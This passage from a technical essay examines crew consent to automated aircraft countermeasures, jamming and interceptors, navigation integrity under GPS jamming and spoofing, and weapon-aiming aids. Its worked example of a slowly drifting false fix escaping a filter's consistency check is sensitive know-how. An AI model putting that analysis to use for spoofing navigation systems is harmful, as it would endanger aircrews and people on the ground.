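If the crew has consented in advance, a designer could instead use those two seconds to let the software observe the suspected missile for longer before it declares a threat, which should remove some false alarms. From 3 km, the extra observation takes the same time as asking the pilot. If the pilot's only evidence would be the warning tone, the extra sensor data probably improve the decision more than the pilot's button press does. Asking the pilot is more useful when the pilot can look outside or knows that the aircraft is passing a burning oil well.

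The software can observe for only a limited time. *Large Aircraft Infrared Countermeasures (LAIRCM) Systems Engineering Case Study* (Albery, 2012) describes a US Air Force system that uses lasers to jam heat-seeking missiles. The system's warning sensor has to declare a missile before its rocket motor burns out, which takes only a few seconds for a shoulder-fired missile.

Before countermeasures were automatic, crews relied on a kind of advance permission. *TM 55-1510-220-10*, an older US Army aeroplane manual, tells both pilots to scan the ground for missile launches. Whoever sees one fires the flares, takes command of the dispenser and then tells the other pilot. *TM 1-1520-240-10* has a similar rule for an earlier flare system on the CH-47. If the missile detector is out of action, the crew member who sees the launch fires the flares and then announces it over the intercom. Neither procedure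 includes asking the aircraft commander first. The Army had already given conditional permission, and the person using it had seen the missile. An automatic mode gives similar permission to software, but the crew usually can't see the evidence the software acts on.

### Acting wrongly and acting late

The ALE-47's automatic response can do harm when there is no missile. BAE Systems says the response "maximizes protection", which may well be true against missiles but does not account for this harm.

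The most obvious drawback of false alarms is that they waste flares. The CH-47 has four magazines with up to 30 cartridges each. An occasional false alarm would hardly matter, but flying over a burning town at night could trigger many in an hour and leave the crew short of flares when a real missile came. In the simulated F-16, automatic release continues even after the stock falls below the warning level the pilot chose. The light from flares can also show people on the ground where a blacked-out aircraft is.

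Fire is a more serious risk. In *Airborne Expendable Countermeasure Certification Techniques*, McLaughlin reports US Navy flight tests of a new dispenser under the AV-8B, a jump jet. The decoys struck the underside of the fuselage, which on that aircraft is soaked in fuel and oil, and set it alight. McLaughlin adds that some chaff or decoy material almost always hits or narrowly misses the aircraft, usually without damage. The testers worry most about material that collects in gaps in the skin, where it could interfere with the flight controls or cause severe burns. Albery warns that repeated false alarms would probably create unacceptable hazards to other people and to property.

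The cost of acting late is the aircraft and everyone in it. A simple inequality puts the two costs together. Let p be the chance that a warning is real, e the amount by which the response lowers a real missile's chance of hitting, L the loss if it hits, and C the expected harm from the response itself. Responding is worthwhile if

p × e × L > C.

In the earlier invented example, the chance of a real missile was 9%. Suppose that flares cut the chance of a hit by 50 percentage points. The left side is then 0.09 × 0.5 × L, or 4.5% of L. Over open sea, flares do almost no harm, so the crew should release them on every warning. Over a crowded refuelling point, suppose they have a one in ten chance of starting a fire as deadly as losing the aircraft. C is then 10% of L, so the warning no longer justifies releasing flares. If intelligence raises the chance of a real missile to 49%, the left side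 rises to about 25% of L, and releasing them is justified again.

A crew can do a rough version of this calculation before each part of the flight and change the mode to suit, though nobody does it in the seconds after a warning tone. The gunship pilot's choice was reasonable for an orbit over an empty road at night, but the crew would need to reconsider it before descending over a camp.

The value of e is hard to establish from combat. According to Albery, missiles hit a C-17 transport in December 2003 and a larger C-5 the following month, although both had released flares. The source is a manager at Northrop Grumman, which makes the competing laser system. Albery also cites a pilot's report that the laser deflected a missile fired at a C-130 over Baghdad in January 2006, but we can't tell from a single report whether the missile would have missed anyway.

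Experience with old equipment can also lead crews to choose the wrong mode. FAS's *AN/ALE-47 Countermeasures Dispenser System [CMDS]*, a page last updated in 2000, describes US Navy crews who were used to a limited and unreliable older dispenser, and lists winning their confidence in the ALE-47 as a separate challenge for the replacement programme. A crew that keeps a reliable dispenser in manual mode because the last one was unreliable will avoid wasting flares but respond more slowly to real missiles.

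### What the interlocks prevent

An interlock blocks an action regardless of what the software or the crew has commanded. The CH-47's dispenser has three interlocks, so it cannot release flares while the helicopter's weight is on its wheels, while a safety pin is in its switch, or while the circuit breakers for the firing power are out. The pin cuts the electrical supply that fires the cartridges, so a software error cannot bypass it. A flare fired from a parked helicopter could kill a mechanic or loader working nearby.

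Switching the dispenser off gives less protection than these interlocks. *TM 1-1520-240-10* warns that the emergency jettison switch will eject flares even with the mode switch at OFF, if the pin is out and the landing gear sensor detects no ground contact. It also warns that starting a self-test in flight, with the pin out and the firing power on, may release a countermeasure.

An interlock works only if its sensor correctly indicates whether the aircraft is airborne. A helicopter on maintenance jacks has no weight on its wheels, so its dispenser may treat it as airborne, and the safety pin must then prevent an accidental release. A sensor stuck in the on-ground position would block the flares in flight. The CH-47 has a switch that bypasses the landing gear sensor.

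Terma's *Countermeasures systems* describes a newer dispenser with more of these limits built into its hardware, including restrictions on what each magazine may hold and a minimum interval between releases to protect the aircraft's structure.

But no interlock on these lists can detect people below the aircraft. A helicopter hovering two metres above a loading party has no weight on its wheels, so its dispenser can fire. To prevent this, the CH-47 manual says crews should set the mode switch to OFF or standby for take-off and landing. However, this removes the dispenser's protection while the aircraft is slow, near the ground and exposed to missiles. Albery mentions a missile that badly damaged a DHL cargo plane taking off from Baghdad in 2003. The crew also has to remember to switch the dispenser back on after take-off.

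Laser jamming eases this conflict because it drops nothing that burns. The Air Force's LAIRCM also has a weight-on-wheels interlock, which keeps the laser from firing while the aircraft is on the ground. In flight, LAIRCM needs no action from the crew, according to the GlobalSecurity page *Large Aircraft Infrared Countermeasures (LAIRCM)*. The Army's CIRCM also works without crew action in flight.

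### Radio jamming lasts longer and reaches further

A flare burns out within seconds, and anyone looking out of the window can see it. A laser jammer points a narrow beam at one missile. A radio jammer may transmit for minutes over a wide area and makes no light or sound outside the aircraft.

In the simulated F-16 with an external jamming pod, a lamp on a side panel shows that the jammer has permission to transmit. The jammer can keep transmitting until the pilot cancels the permission or moves another switch that silences the aircraft's radio emissions. The lamp doesn't show whether the hostile radar has lost the aircraft or whether the jamming is also disrupting a friendly radar. The threat display may offer a clue if the hostile radar changes its behaviour, but that can happen for other reasons.

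On the same F-16, a pilot can consent to jamming almost by accident. In automatic and semi-automatic modes, a single press permits both the dispenser and the jamming pod to act, so a pilot who wants only flares also lets the pod transmit. According to the guide, holding the switch on the ground may make the pod radiate, so ground staff have to keep clear.

Other systems link the warning to the countermeasure without anyone pressing a switch. One is the ALQ-211, which equips the CV-22 tiltrotor and some exported F-16s. According to its manufacturer, L3Harris, it estimates the distance to a threat and, if the aircraft is within lethal range, immediately starts jamming and cues chaff and flares.

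Jamming can affect people outside the aircraft because the jammer has to transmit on frequencies that the hostile radar uses, and civilian and friendly equipment may use them as well. A wrong identification therefore does more harm with jamming than with flares. If the threat library lists a friendly radar as hostile, the aid may jam a radar that is helping to protect the aircraft.

Consultation with frequency managers has to take place before the flight because there is no time for it once a missile is in the air. US forces keep a joint restricted frequency list for this purpose. It includes frequencies that nobody may deliberately jam, such as distress channels, frequencies that friendly units need for an operation, and enemy frequencies that intelligence units are monitoring. Planners can then take those users into account when they set the jammer's permitted responses. For peacetime training,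 they also have to coordinate with civil aviation and spectrum authorities, and air traffic controllers need to know about chaff because it can appear on their radar.

During the flight, the other aircraft in the formation and the controller need to know when the jammer starts and stops, because they may otherwise mistake its effects for a fault or an enemy attack. After the flight, a log of times, frequencies and triggers would help to explain any interference and correct the library entry that caused it.

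### A new route leaves time to ask

Some defensive aids respond to a threat by proposing a route around it. A detour takes minutes, so crew members usually have time to consent, but they also have more to check.

The gunship's computer might receive a report of a missile launcher near the road and draw a new path. A 60 km detour would take about seven minutes at 500 km/h, leaving the troops on the ground with no aircraft overhead for that time. The gunship would use more fuel and might enter airspace that belongs to another aircraft or an artillery unit. The new path could also bring it closer to an unreported launcher, because the computer can avoid only the threats in its data.

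The display shows all of this as a line on a map. A crew can't judge the line without knowing which threat it avoids, how old the threat report is, how much fuel will remain and what the aircraft gives up by turning. If the computer turned the aircraft by itself, the crew might not notice which assumption had changed.

Aids that plan detours around threats depend heavily on information from outside the aircraft. In *PEO discusses future of Mobility*, a 2026 interview from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, Kevin Stamey, who is responsible for the US Air Force's tanker and transport programmes, describes a crew flying to a runway that no longer exists. Without a better data connection, they might learn this only on final approach, with too little fuel to divert. An aid using the same outdated information could steer the crew around every known missile but still direct them to that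 runway.

The crew should therefore normally consent to a new route at the time, after talking to the air controller and to whoever depends on the aircraft. But the pilot has only a few seconds to turn away from a missile, as with releasing a flare, so the pilot turns first and tells the others afterwards.

### When one aid coordinates several responses

Designers increasingly connect these separate responses to a single controller. Janes describes the ALQ-213 as combining radar warning, jamming and countermeasure dispensing. US F-16s, A-10s and C-130s use this controller, which selects jamming and countermeasures together in manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. According to its maker, Terma (2022), users can program its automatic reactions. Two air forces could therefore buy the same controller but ask their crews to consent to different actions.

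Smaller aircraft are getting combined equipment too. *Leonardo DRS to Produce DAIRCM Defensive System for USMC UH-1Y and AH-1Z* (D'Urso, 2026) reported in November that the US Navy's aviation procurement command had ordered initial production of a system for two types of Marine Corps helicopter. The system combines missile warning, laser warning, gunfire detection and a laser jammer.

Coordinated countermeasures can protect an aircraft better than separate devices, but the crew's permission then covers more actions. LAIRCM normally uses its laser. If several missiles arrive and no laser turret is free, it can trigger the ALE-47 to fire flares instead. Albery notes that crews can choose whether LAIRCM or a separate warning system controls the automatic flares, and that lights in the pilot's view indicate a detected missile or a flare release. A crew that relies on the laser because the forest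 below is dry may therefore have permitted flares as well. They need to know this before they fly over the forest, because the light comes on too late to prevent a fire.

Newer dispensers offer an even wider choice of countermeasures. BAE Systems' *Next-generation countermeasures dispenser to provide advanced threat protection for aircraft* (2018) announced one that can hold flares, decoys that transmit radio signals, and interceptors that physically destroy a missile. The dispenser selects from a database of proven combinations to suit the threat. A crew that consents to "a countermeasure" from such a dispenser may be permitting anything from a flare to a small guided weapon.

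The US Air Force wants interceptors of this kind for its tankers and transports. TWZ's *Mini Missiles Used To Shoot Down Incoming Missiles Eyed For USAF Tanker* traces the idea to a 2015 research project for a missile about a metre long. Stamey regards interceptors as a last line of protection that would work against both heat-seeking and radar-guided missiles, whereas jamming and decoys work against only some missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Arm Tanker, Cargo Aircraft with Active Defenses*, the service plans to spend $508 million on the programme through 2031. Its budget document describes processors that "decide what threat is inbound and which aircraft is being targeted" and then determine the best way to defeat it. The same magazine's *Lawmakers Want USAF to Move Faster in Arming Tankers with Active Defenses* reports that a House committee is pressing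 for a first usable version by the end of 2031.

The budget document's wording covers every decision except consent. It would have software judge the threat and choose the response, as in the ALE-47's semi-automatic and automatic modes, but an error would have much worse results. Mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile wastes flares if the response is to release them, but if the response is to launch an interceptor, it may kill the other crew, much as the Patriot battery killed the Tornado's. It may be impossible to call the interceptor back, and even a successful hit produces falling debris.

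The phrase "which aircraft is being targeted" also suggests that one aircraft's equipment might defend another. A tanker crew would then be consenting to use its small stock of interceptors to protect another aircraft, and to fire a weapon through a formation. TWZ lists limited stock among the main difficulties with interceptors. If several are launched at once, they may also be wasted if something else destroys their target first.

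Interceptors may leave more time for a person to decide than flares do, because the Air Force wants them for long-range threats. If the tanker's sensors detect a missile 30 km away, closing at 1,000 metres per second, it will arrive in 30 seconds. If classifying the missile takes 5 seconds and the interceptor needs 10 to reach it, the crew has up to 15 seconds to look at the other aircraft nearby and refuse the shot. If the sensors first detect the same missile at 10 km, it will arrive in 10 seconds, and even an automatic launch would be too late. The crew's control over an interceptor would therefore depend largely on the sensors, which account for $50 million of the $68 million that the Air Force has requested for 2027.

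US policy on autonomous weapons exempts some onboard defences from its most senior review, but a single automatic mode for every response would still be a poor design. A crew could reasonably permit automatic use of laser jamming for a whole flight, flares except near the ground, and radio jamming within limits set by planners. Interceptors need a separate permission that the crew can withdraw without turning off automatic flares, and that ends when friendly aircraft come close.

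## Position data: satellite navigation, inertial sensors and interference

A crew may permit automatic flares everywhere except near a camp, or allow jamming only inside an area that planners drew on a map. These limits, and any weapon release that relies on coordinates, work only if the aircraft's computed position is correct. The crew sees that position as a symbol on a map or a row of digits, and a wrong position can look the same as a correct one.

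### How satellite and inertial navigation correct each other

A satellite receiver calculates positions, called fixes, that are usually a few metres off. The errors don't build up, so a fix after ten hours is as accurate as one after ten minutes. But the satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, as *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) explains, and their signals arrive so faint that other transmissions can easily disturb them.

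Unlike satellite navigation, an inertial system gives smooth, rapid position updates, and radio signals cannot disturb its sensors, but its error grows with time.

Most modern aircraft combine satellite and inertial data with a Kalman filter, a calculation that repeats once a second or faster. The inertial system predicts the aircraft's current position, and the satellite receiver supplies a fix. The filter moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the fix, by an amount that depends on the estimated error in each. Over time, it also uses the differences between predictions and fixes to estimate faults in the inertial sensors, such as an accelerometer that reads slightly high, and corrects for them.

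If the satellite signals disappear, the inertial system continues from a recent fix with freshly calibrated sensors. A sudden jump in the satellite fix shows up as a mismatch with the position the inertial system predicted.

The drawback of combining the two sources is that they are no longer independent. According to *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025), false satellite positions can cause errors to build up in an aircraft's inertial reference system. A pilot who compares the satellite and inertial positions may then be checking a false fix against a position that the same false data has altered. Some aircraft also keep an inertial position that uses no satellite data after take-off. It is less accurate than the combined position but much better as a check.

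### Accuracy and integrity

Accuracy is how close a measurement usually is to the true value, while integrity is how far the crew can trust it to be within stated limits, including a timely warning when it isn't. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on how receivers check satellite signals against one another, sets out the quantities that define integrity, using the example of LPV-200, a satellite-guided landing approach down to about 200 feet above the ground.

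| Quantity | Meaning | LPV-200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert limit | The largest position error the operation can tolerate | 35 m vertically, 40 m horizontally |
| Time to alert | The longest acceptable delay before a warning | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | The chance that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning | Below 1 in 5 million per approach |
| Protection level | An error bound that the receiver calculates in flight, which the true error should exceed without warning no more often than the integrity risk allows | Must stay below the alert limit |

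The accuracy requirement for the same approach is a vertical error below 4 metres 95% of the time. This allows an error of 5 metres on one approach in twenty, whereas an unannounced error of 36 metres is allowed on fewer than one in five million. A few days of test flights could check the accuracy figure, but nobody can fly enough approaches to check the integrity figure directly, so engineers have to calculate it from assumptions about how often and in what ways satellites fail.

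An accurate position can still be unfit for use. When few satellites are in view, a receiver may calculate a protection level, or bound on its possible vertical error, of 50 metres even though the true error is 2 metres. If the limit for the approach is 35 metres, the crew must abandon it. An inaccurate position that looks precise is more dangerous. A display that gives coordinates to the nearest metre will still do so when the position is 300 metres wrong, because the number of digits depends on the display format.

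The same quantities could describe a weapon release. The alert limit might be the distance from the target to the nearest friendly troops, minus the distance at which the weapon can injure them. The warning would have to arrive before release, since a later warning could only help explain an error.

### Comparing a fix with a prediction

The basic check on a fix asks whether it is plausibly close to the prediction. Along one direction, let z be the measured position and p the predicted one. Let σ<sub>z</sub> and σ<sub>p</sub> be the expected spreads (standard deviations) of their errors. If the errors are independent, the expected spread of the difference is

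s = √(σ<sub>z</sub>² + σ<sub>p</sub>²).

The software then calculates

t = |z − p| ÷ s

and rejects the fix if t exceeds a threshold T.

As an invented example, if the fix has a spread of 3 metres and the prediction a spread of 4 metres, the combined spread s is 5 metres. A fix 20 metres from the prediction gives t = 20/5 = 4 and fails a threshold of 3. A fix 10 metres away gives t = 2, which is allowed to pass because healthy equipment produces a difference at least that large about one time in twenty.

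For several directions at once, the filter combines the differences into a single number. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) gives the standard form, rᵀS⁻¹r, where r lists the differences and S holds their expected spreads and correlations. The filter compares the result with a threshold from the chi-square distribution, which describes how large such a sum of squares should be by chance. An aircraft can run this test in flight because it doesn't require the true position. It does require accurate spreads, because a bad fix can look normal if the filter overestimates them.

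Setting T, like setting the threshold for a missile warning, means trading false alarms against missed detections. If 99.7% of healthy fixes pass the threshold, a system that takes one fix a second would raise about 11 false alarms an hour. *IM-GIV* (2024), a study of navigation that combines satellites, inertial sensors and a camera, sets a target of one false alarm in 100,000 hours. A higher threshold can meet that target but lets larger faults go undetected.

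A failed test also doesn't identify the cause. In experiments in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), strong counterfeit signals reliably pushed the test values of three phones above the threshold, but the values also rose when the genuine signals were weak or bounced off surroundings.

The test can detect a fault only when measurements disagree. *Advanced RAIM* gives the example of two measurements of the same position, 0 and 10, each with an expected spread of 1. The difference between them is about 7 times its own expected spread, so at least one is almost certainly faulty. If both were wrong by the same amount, they would agree and the test would not detect the fault. The chapter records two faults of this kind in GLONASS, the Russian satellite system, which affected several satellites together and involved no hostile transmitter.

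### Slow errors and independent fixes

A slow error is harder to detect than a sudden one because the filter has time to correct its prediction towards the false fixes.

The same invented filter, with one fix a second, would not detect a fault that makes the fixes drift sideways by 1 metre a second. With spreads of 4 and 3 metres, the filter moves its estimate 64% of the way towards each fix (16 ÷ 25). Each second the fault adds 1 metre to the difference between fix and prediction, and the correction removes 64% of that difference. The two balance when the difference is about 1.6 metres (1 ÷ 0.64), which gives t ≈ 0.3, far below the threshold. After five minutes the estimate is 300 metres wrong and the fault has not triggered an alarm.

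Averaging makes a steady error easier to detect because random errors partly cancel while the steady one remains. The average of n independent differences has a spread of 5 ÷ √n metres, so a steady difference of 1.6 metres reaches three times that spread after about 92 fixes. The filter would typically detect the fault in about a minute and a half, when the position would be about 90 metres off.

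Real filters also compare speeds and accelerations, and can do better. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) points out that inertial sensors immediately register the jolts an aircraft receives from gusts and turbulence, which gives the software more to compare. Still, an earlier position-based method it reviews took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres a second, by which time the error had reached 75 metres. Watching for longer also has a limit, because the check is trustworthy only for a limited time. According to the trade magazine *Inside GNSS*, these methods need satellite data to calibrate the inertial sensors, so a small false correction can gradually make the inertial reference inaccurate.

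Other sources of position can break the circle:

- A terrain system measures the height of the ground passing below and matches the profile to a stored map, though it has nothing to match over the sea or a flat desert.
- A radar or camera can measure the direction and distance of a bridge whose coordinates the crew has, provided that they pick the right bridge.
- A star tracker measures the directions of stars. No transmitter on the ground can move a star, but cloud can hide it, and the resulting position also depends on how precisely the system measures which way is down.
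- Ground radio beacons give bearings or distances where a state still operates them.

A disagreement between two position sources doesn't show which one is wrong, but a third source often will. *IM-GIV* runs a separate test on the satellite, inertial and camera measurements for this purpose. The third source has to be independent in practice, because a terrain system that starts its search at a false satellite position may match the profile to the wrong valley.

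### Fifteen minutes without satellites

Suppose the gunship loses satellite navigation and its inertial position drifts by 0.8 nautical miles an hour. If the drift is linear, the error after 15 minutes is

0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 nautical miles, or about 370 metres.

At the same rate, the inertial position would stay within the limits of various civil procedures for the times below. These times assume no error at the start and make no allowance for the pilot straying from the route.

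| Use | Tolerance | Time until drift reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruising on a wide route | 5 nautical miles | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| Flying a standard arrival route | 1 nautical mile | 75 minutes |
| Flying a basic satellite approach | 0.3 nautical miles | 22 minutes |
| LPV-200 approach | 40 metres | Under 2 minutes |

After 15 minutes the gunship can still fly home, stay inside a large block of airspace and point its camera at roughly the right stretch of road. It can probably also aim its gun at a truck that its camera keeps in view, because aiming uses the truck's position relative to the aircraft, and the 370-metre error shifts both positions equally.

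An error of 370 metres could put the shell in the next village, so the crew should not pass the truck's computed coordinates to another aircraft, or fire at coordinates sent from the ground without seeing the target.

The figure of 370 metres is an estimate. Inertial errors rise and fall in a cycle of about 84 minutes, so the error at a given moment may be larger or smaller than steady drift would produce. Manufacturers also often quote drift as a figure that half of results exceed, in which case a crew that wanted a reliable limit would have to allow for considerably more.

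### How often aircraft lose or receive false positions

Jamming drowns out satellite signals so that the receiver cannot calculate its position, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that make it calculate a false position. The best public figures on both kinds of interference come from civil aviation.

The *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts losses of GPS, the American satellite system, in data that aircraft record automatically. The rate rose from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, which late reports may raise. The data since August 2021 include about 1.5 million losses in 30.7 million flights.

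Reports of interference have grown faster than recorded GPS losses. According to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*, reports of jamming to IATA were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023 and reports of spoofing were 193% higher, while the recorded rate of GPS losses rose by 43%. Part of the gap may reflect a real rise in spoofing, since a receiver that accepts a counterfeit signal may not register a loss. But pilots reported only between 2.6% and 8.1% of interference, according to a workshop presentation published by ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation agency. With so few events reported, a modest change in how often pilots file reports could look like a large change in interference.

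EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, tracks satellite navigation interference using the integrity value that aircraft broadcast with their position. The value ranges from 0, for an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles, to 11, for a position known to within 7.5 metres. EASA treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad values, and looks for several aircraft reporting bad values in the same area. On 25 November 2026 it listed 43 regions of airspace as mainly affected over the previous week and 49 over the previous 30 days, from Warsaw and Helsinki to Delhi and Bangkok.

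This method can miss an aircraft that accepts a counterfeit signal, because the aircraft may broadcast a false position with a good integrity value. EASA therefore also looks for jumps in position that no aircraft could make. Averaging can also hide short events. Dozens of aircraft had trouble over the Netherlands and nearby airspace on 9 November (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*), but the Dutch region isn't on EASA's 30-day list.

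None of these figures measures the rate for military aircraft. Military aircraft fly closer to the transmitters, and IATA names military forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. But many military receivers can use encrypted signals that are harder to counterfeit. The civil figures show that a crew should expect interference even far from any battlefield.

### Errors that spread to other equipment

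Aircraft use satellite position and time for much more than the map. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin issued in July, lists effects on flight guidance, wind and ground speed displays, clocks and fuel calculations. Aircraft have made turns that nobody commanded. Wrong clock times have caused equipment to discard text messages between pilots and controllers.

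The most worrying example is the terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and sounds "pull up" if a collision seems likely. If the position is false, the alert can sound when no terrain is near, and some crews have climbed steeply without first coordinating with air traffic control. The alert also takes priority over warnings about other aircraft, even when the climb is taking the crew towards one. IATA also lists the opposite failure, in which the system gives no alert when the ground is close.

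Engineers may not know of every such link. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference & Signal Manipulation*, a notice from the international pilots' federation, warns of effects on systems that people had not recognised as dependent on satellite navigation.

Defensive and weapon-aiming aids depend on accurate position, ground speed and time. Some equipment locates a hostile radar from the radar's direction and the aircraft's own position. If the aircraft's position is wrong, the radar's symbol will be in the wrong place, and a routing aid will draw a detour around that place. A wrong ground speed gives a wrong wind estimate, which the gun's aiming calculation may use. If clocks differ, sensor fusion may treat two reports of one launcher as two launchers.

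The errors can also outlast the interference, so a crew that has left a known danger area can't assume that its position data is reliable again. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. The ICAO presentation describes 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% broadcast a good integrity value again once they left the area, but about 10% were still broadcasting a value of 0 when they reached oceanic airspace, after crossing Europe.

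EASA says no cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Crews usually notice jamming at once because equipment stops working, while spoofing may take longer to recognise. In its bulletin, EASA advises crews to check their position against ground beacons, compare satellite time with another clock, and watch the aircraft's estimate of its position uncertainty. That estimate is the weakest of the three checks, because a filter that has accepted a false fix may calculate a small uncertainty around the wrong position.

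### Coordinates that people enter or pass on

Perfect navigation doesn't help if the target's coordinates are wrong. Many such errors begin with a number that is valid but means something else.

One cause is the map datum, the model of the Earth's shape and position that coordinates refer to. The same latitude and longitude mark different points under different datums. In Japan, the old national datum and the one GPS uses differ by more than 400 metres. If a soldier reads coordinates from an old map and a crew enters them as GPS coordinates, the weapon will land in the wrong place even if every digit is correct.

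Mixing up coordinate formats causes similar trouble. A latitude of 31° 36′ 30″ (degrees, minutes and seconds) equals 31° 36.50′. If someone enters it as 31° 36.30′, the error is 0.2 of a minute, or about 370 metres, the same as a quarter of an hour of inertial drift.

The size of the position error depends on which digit is mistyped. An error of one degree of latitude moves the point 111 km, and the crew will probably notice because it falls in another province. An error of one second moves it about 31 metres. Errors between these sizes are the hardest to notice, because the point still falls in the right district and looks plausible on the map.

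*'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, a Washington Post report (Loeb, 2002), describes the best-known case, in which a change of coordinate format contributed to friendly-fire deaths. On 5 December 2001, a US air controller with special forces north of Kandahar was directing strikes on a Taliban position. He used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate its coordinates in minutes and seconds for a Navy F/A-18, then recalculated them in decimal degrees for the crew of an approaching B-52 bomber. The receiver's battery then died. When he replaced it, the receiver displayed its own location, and he read those coordinates to the bomber's crew.

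The 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb killed three American and five Afghan soldiers, and wounded 20 Americans and 18 Afghans. Hamid Karzai, who was about to lead Afghanistan's interim government, was nearby and was slightly injured.

The casualties are well established, but the battery explanation has weaker support. Loeb attributes it to one unnamed senior defence official, and US Central Command declined to comment because its review was unfinished. *Air Power Against Terror*, Benjamin Lambeth's 2005 history of the campaign, written for the research organisation RAND, repeats the explanation but cites newspaper reports, including Loeb's. A Pentagon report on ten incidents, released days after Loeb's article, blamed some of them on communication and procedural errors. Jelinek's (2002) Associated Press account of the report doesn't mention a battery. Time's *The Curse of 'Friendly Fire'*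 later reported that the device itself transmitted the position to the bomber, whereas in Loeb's version the controller called it in.

The difference matters for preventing another such strike. The controller had a chance to notice the numbers if he read them aloud, but if the device sent them, a safeguard would have to be in the equipment. Loeb's version seems more likely, because it comes from someone with access to official information and describes the steps in detail.

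In either version, the bomb went accurately to the coordinates it received. A read-back, in which the crew repeats the coordinates to the controller, would not have caught the error, because it checks only that the crew heard them correctly. A useful check needs separate information. If the bomber's crew had the controller's own position, they could have compared it with the target's and found almost no distance between them. Designers could also prevent a receiver from labeling its own location as a target, or have it show a plain warning after every restart. The official told Loeb that the mistake was understandable under stress and that the services had a serious training problem. Training would help, but a controller would still have to remember, during a battle, what the receiver does after a battery change.

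### What the crew should see, and which aids should stop

When a position becomes uncertain, the display should show how large the error could be. A circle around the aircraft or target symbol, drawn to the scale of the map, would be more useful than a warning light. If the circle around a targeted truck also covers a mosque and a friendly checkpoint, the crew can see at once that the coordinates aren't accurate enough to aim a weapon.

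The crew also needs to know which sources the position currently relies on, when an independent source last confirmed it, and whether the satellite signal is missing or conflicts with another source. A missing signal and a conflict call for different responses. When the signal is lost, the position error grows from a known moment at a roughly known rate. If the sources disagree, the position may have been wrong for some time, and the crew should question coordinates they have already passed on.

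Aids should then lose authority according to what they take from the position data. One possible arrangement is this:

| Aid | Use of position | When the position is doubtful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flares or laser triggered by a missile warning | None | Stay automatic |
| Flares or jamming restricted by area | Whether the aircraft is inside a permitted area | Enlarge each forbidden area by the protection level |
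| Routing around threats | Where the aircraft and threats are | Propose routes, but make no automatic turns |
| Map-based terrain warning | Where the aircraft is over the stored terrain | Keep warning, marked as doubtful; never climb automatically |
| Release at stored coordinates | Where the aircraft is, and often where the target is | Block until the crew confirms both from another source |

Switching off every automated aid during interference would be a mistake, because interference may mean that hostile forces are near and the crew may need automatic flares that don't depend on position data. It is harder to decide whether to switch off the terrain warning. A false "pull up" is dangerous, but at night a crew may have no other warning of a hill.

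The automated aid's authority shouldn't be restored automatically when the satellite signal returns, because receivers can keep giving wrong positions long after the interference ends. The crew should restore it after an independent fix matches the receiver's position.

If the integrity monitor raises false alarms, it will automatically withdraw useful aids in the middle of a mission, and crews will learn to bypass it. Civil standards limit such interruptions with a continuity requirement, which for LPV-200 allows at most 8 in a million 15-second periods. A military crew would also need an override for cases such as friendly troops under attack beside a target that the crew can see clearly. The override should apply to one weapon release and record which evidence the crew used in place of the doubtful position.

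## Weapon-aiming aids: what is computed and what the crew confirms

Even when the position data are good, a weapon-aiming aid can place a weapon within a few metres of the chosen point and still destroy the wrong building, because its calculation doesn't include what the building is.

### From measurements to an impact point

The U.S. Navy's *T-45C Weapons System*, a manual for a training jet, describes a simple weapon-aiming aid. The jet's computer continuously calculates where the selected weapon would land if the pilot released it now, using the dive angle, bank angle, airspeed, altitude and wind. A symbol on the glass display in front of the pilot marks that spot.

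An error in any input, such as the target's height, moves the real impact away from the symbol. The manual advises pilots to enter the target's elevation in case the radar altimeter fails, and warns that the symbol may jump around over rugged ground. If the target is 50 metres higher than the computer assumes, a bomb coming down at 30 degrees to the horizontal lands about 87 metres short (50 ÷ tan 30°), while one coming down at 60 degrees lands only 29 metres short.

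Better sensors and practice can reduce these errors, and testers can measure them on a range. Range tests don't show whether a crew can choose the right target, because everyone there already knows which target to hit.

### Four human acts

When the computer does the aiming, people still have four tasks. They identify the target by deciding what the object is, whether it is the one they intend to attack, and whether they may lawfully attack it. They designate it by giving the computer a point to aim at. They permit the release, and they stop the attack if something is wrong.

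How these acts combine depends on the aid. With the T-45C's symbol, the pilot flies the aircraft until the symbol lies over the target and then presses the release button. With other aids, the crew designates a point, the display shows the pilot where to steer, and the pilot presses the button early and holds it down. The computer then releases the weapon at the calculated moment, but only if the button is still down.

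| Act | Pilot releases on the symbol | Computer releases while the pilot holds consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify | By looking at the target during the attack | Often earlier, by camera, radar or someone else's report |
| Designate | By flying the symbol onto the target | By storing a point in the computer |
| Permit release | By pressing the button at that moment | By pressing and holding the button |
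| Stop | By not pressing | By letting go |

Automatic release times the drop better than a pilot can by hand, and it works at night or through cloud. The pilot's consent also ends as soon as he or she lets go of the button, whereas setting a flare dispenser to automatic gives standing permission.

The drawback is that the pilot consents to a stored point. A pilot who releases on the symbol is usually looking at the target, but one who holds the button for 20 seconds at 200 metres a second starts 4 km before the release point and may have only a marker to look at. If another crew member moves the stored point meanwhile, the held button would permit a release against the new point. A safer design would cancel consent whenever the stored point changes, so the pilot has to press again.

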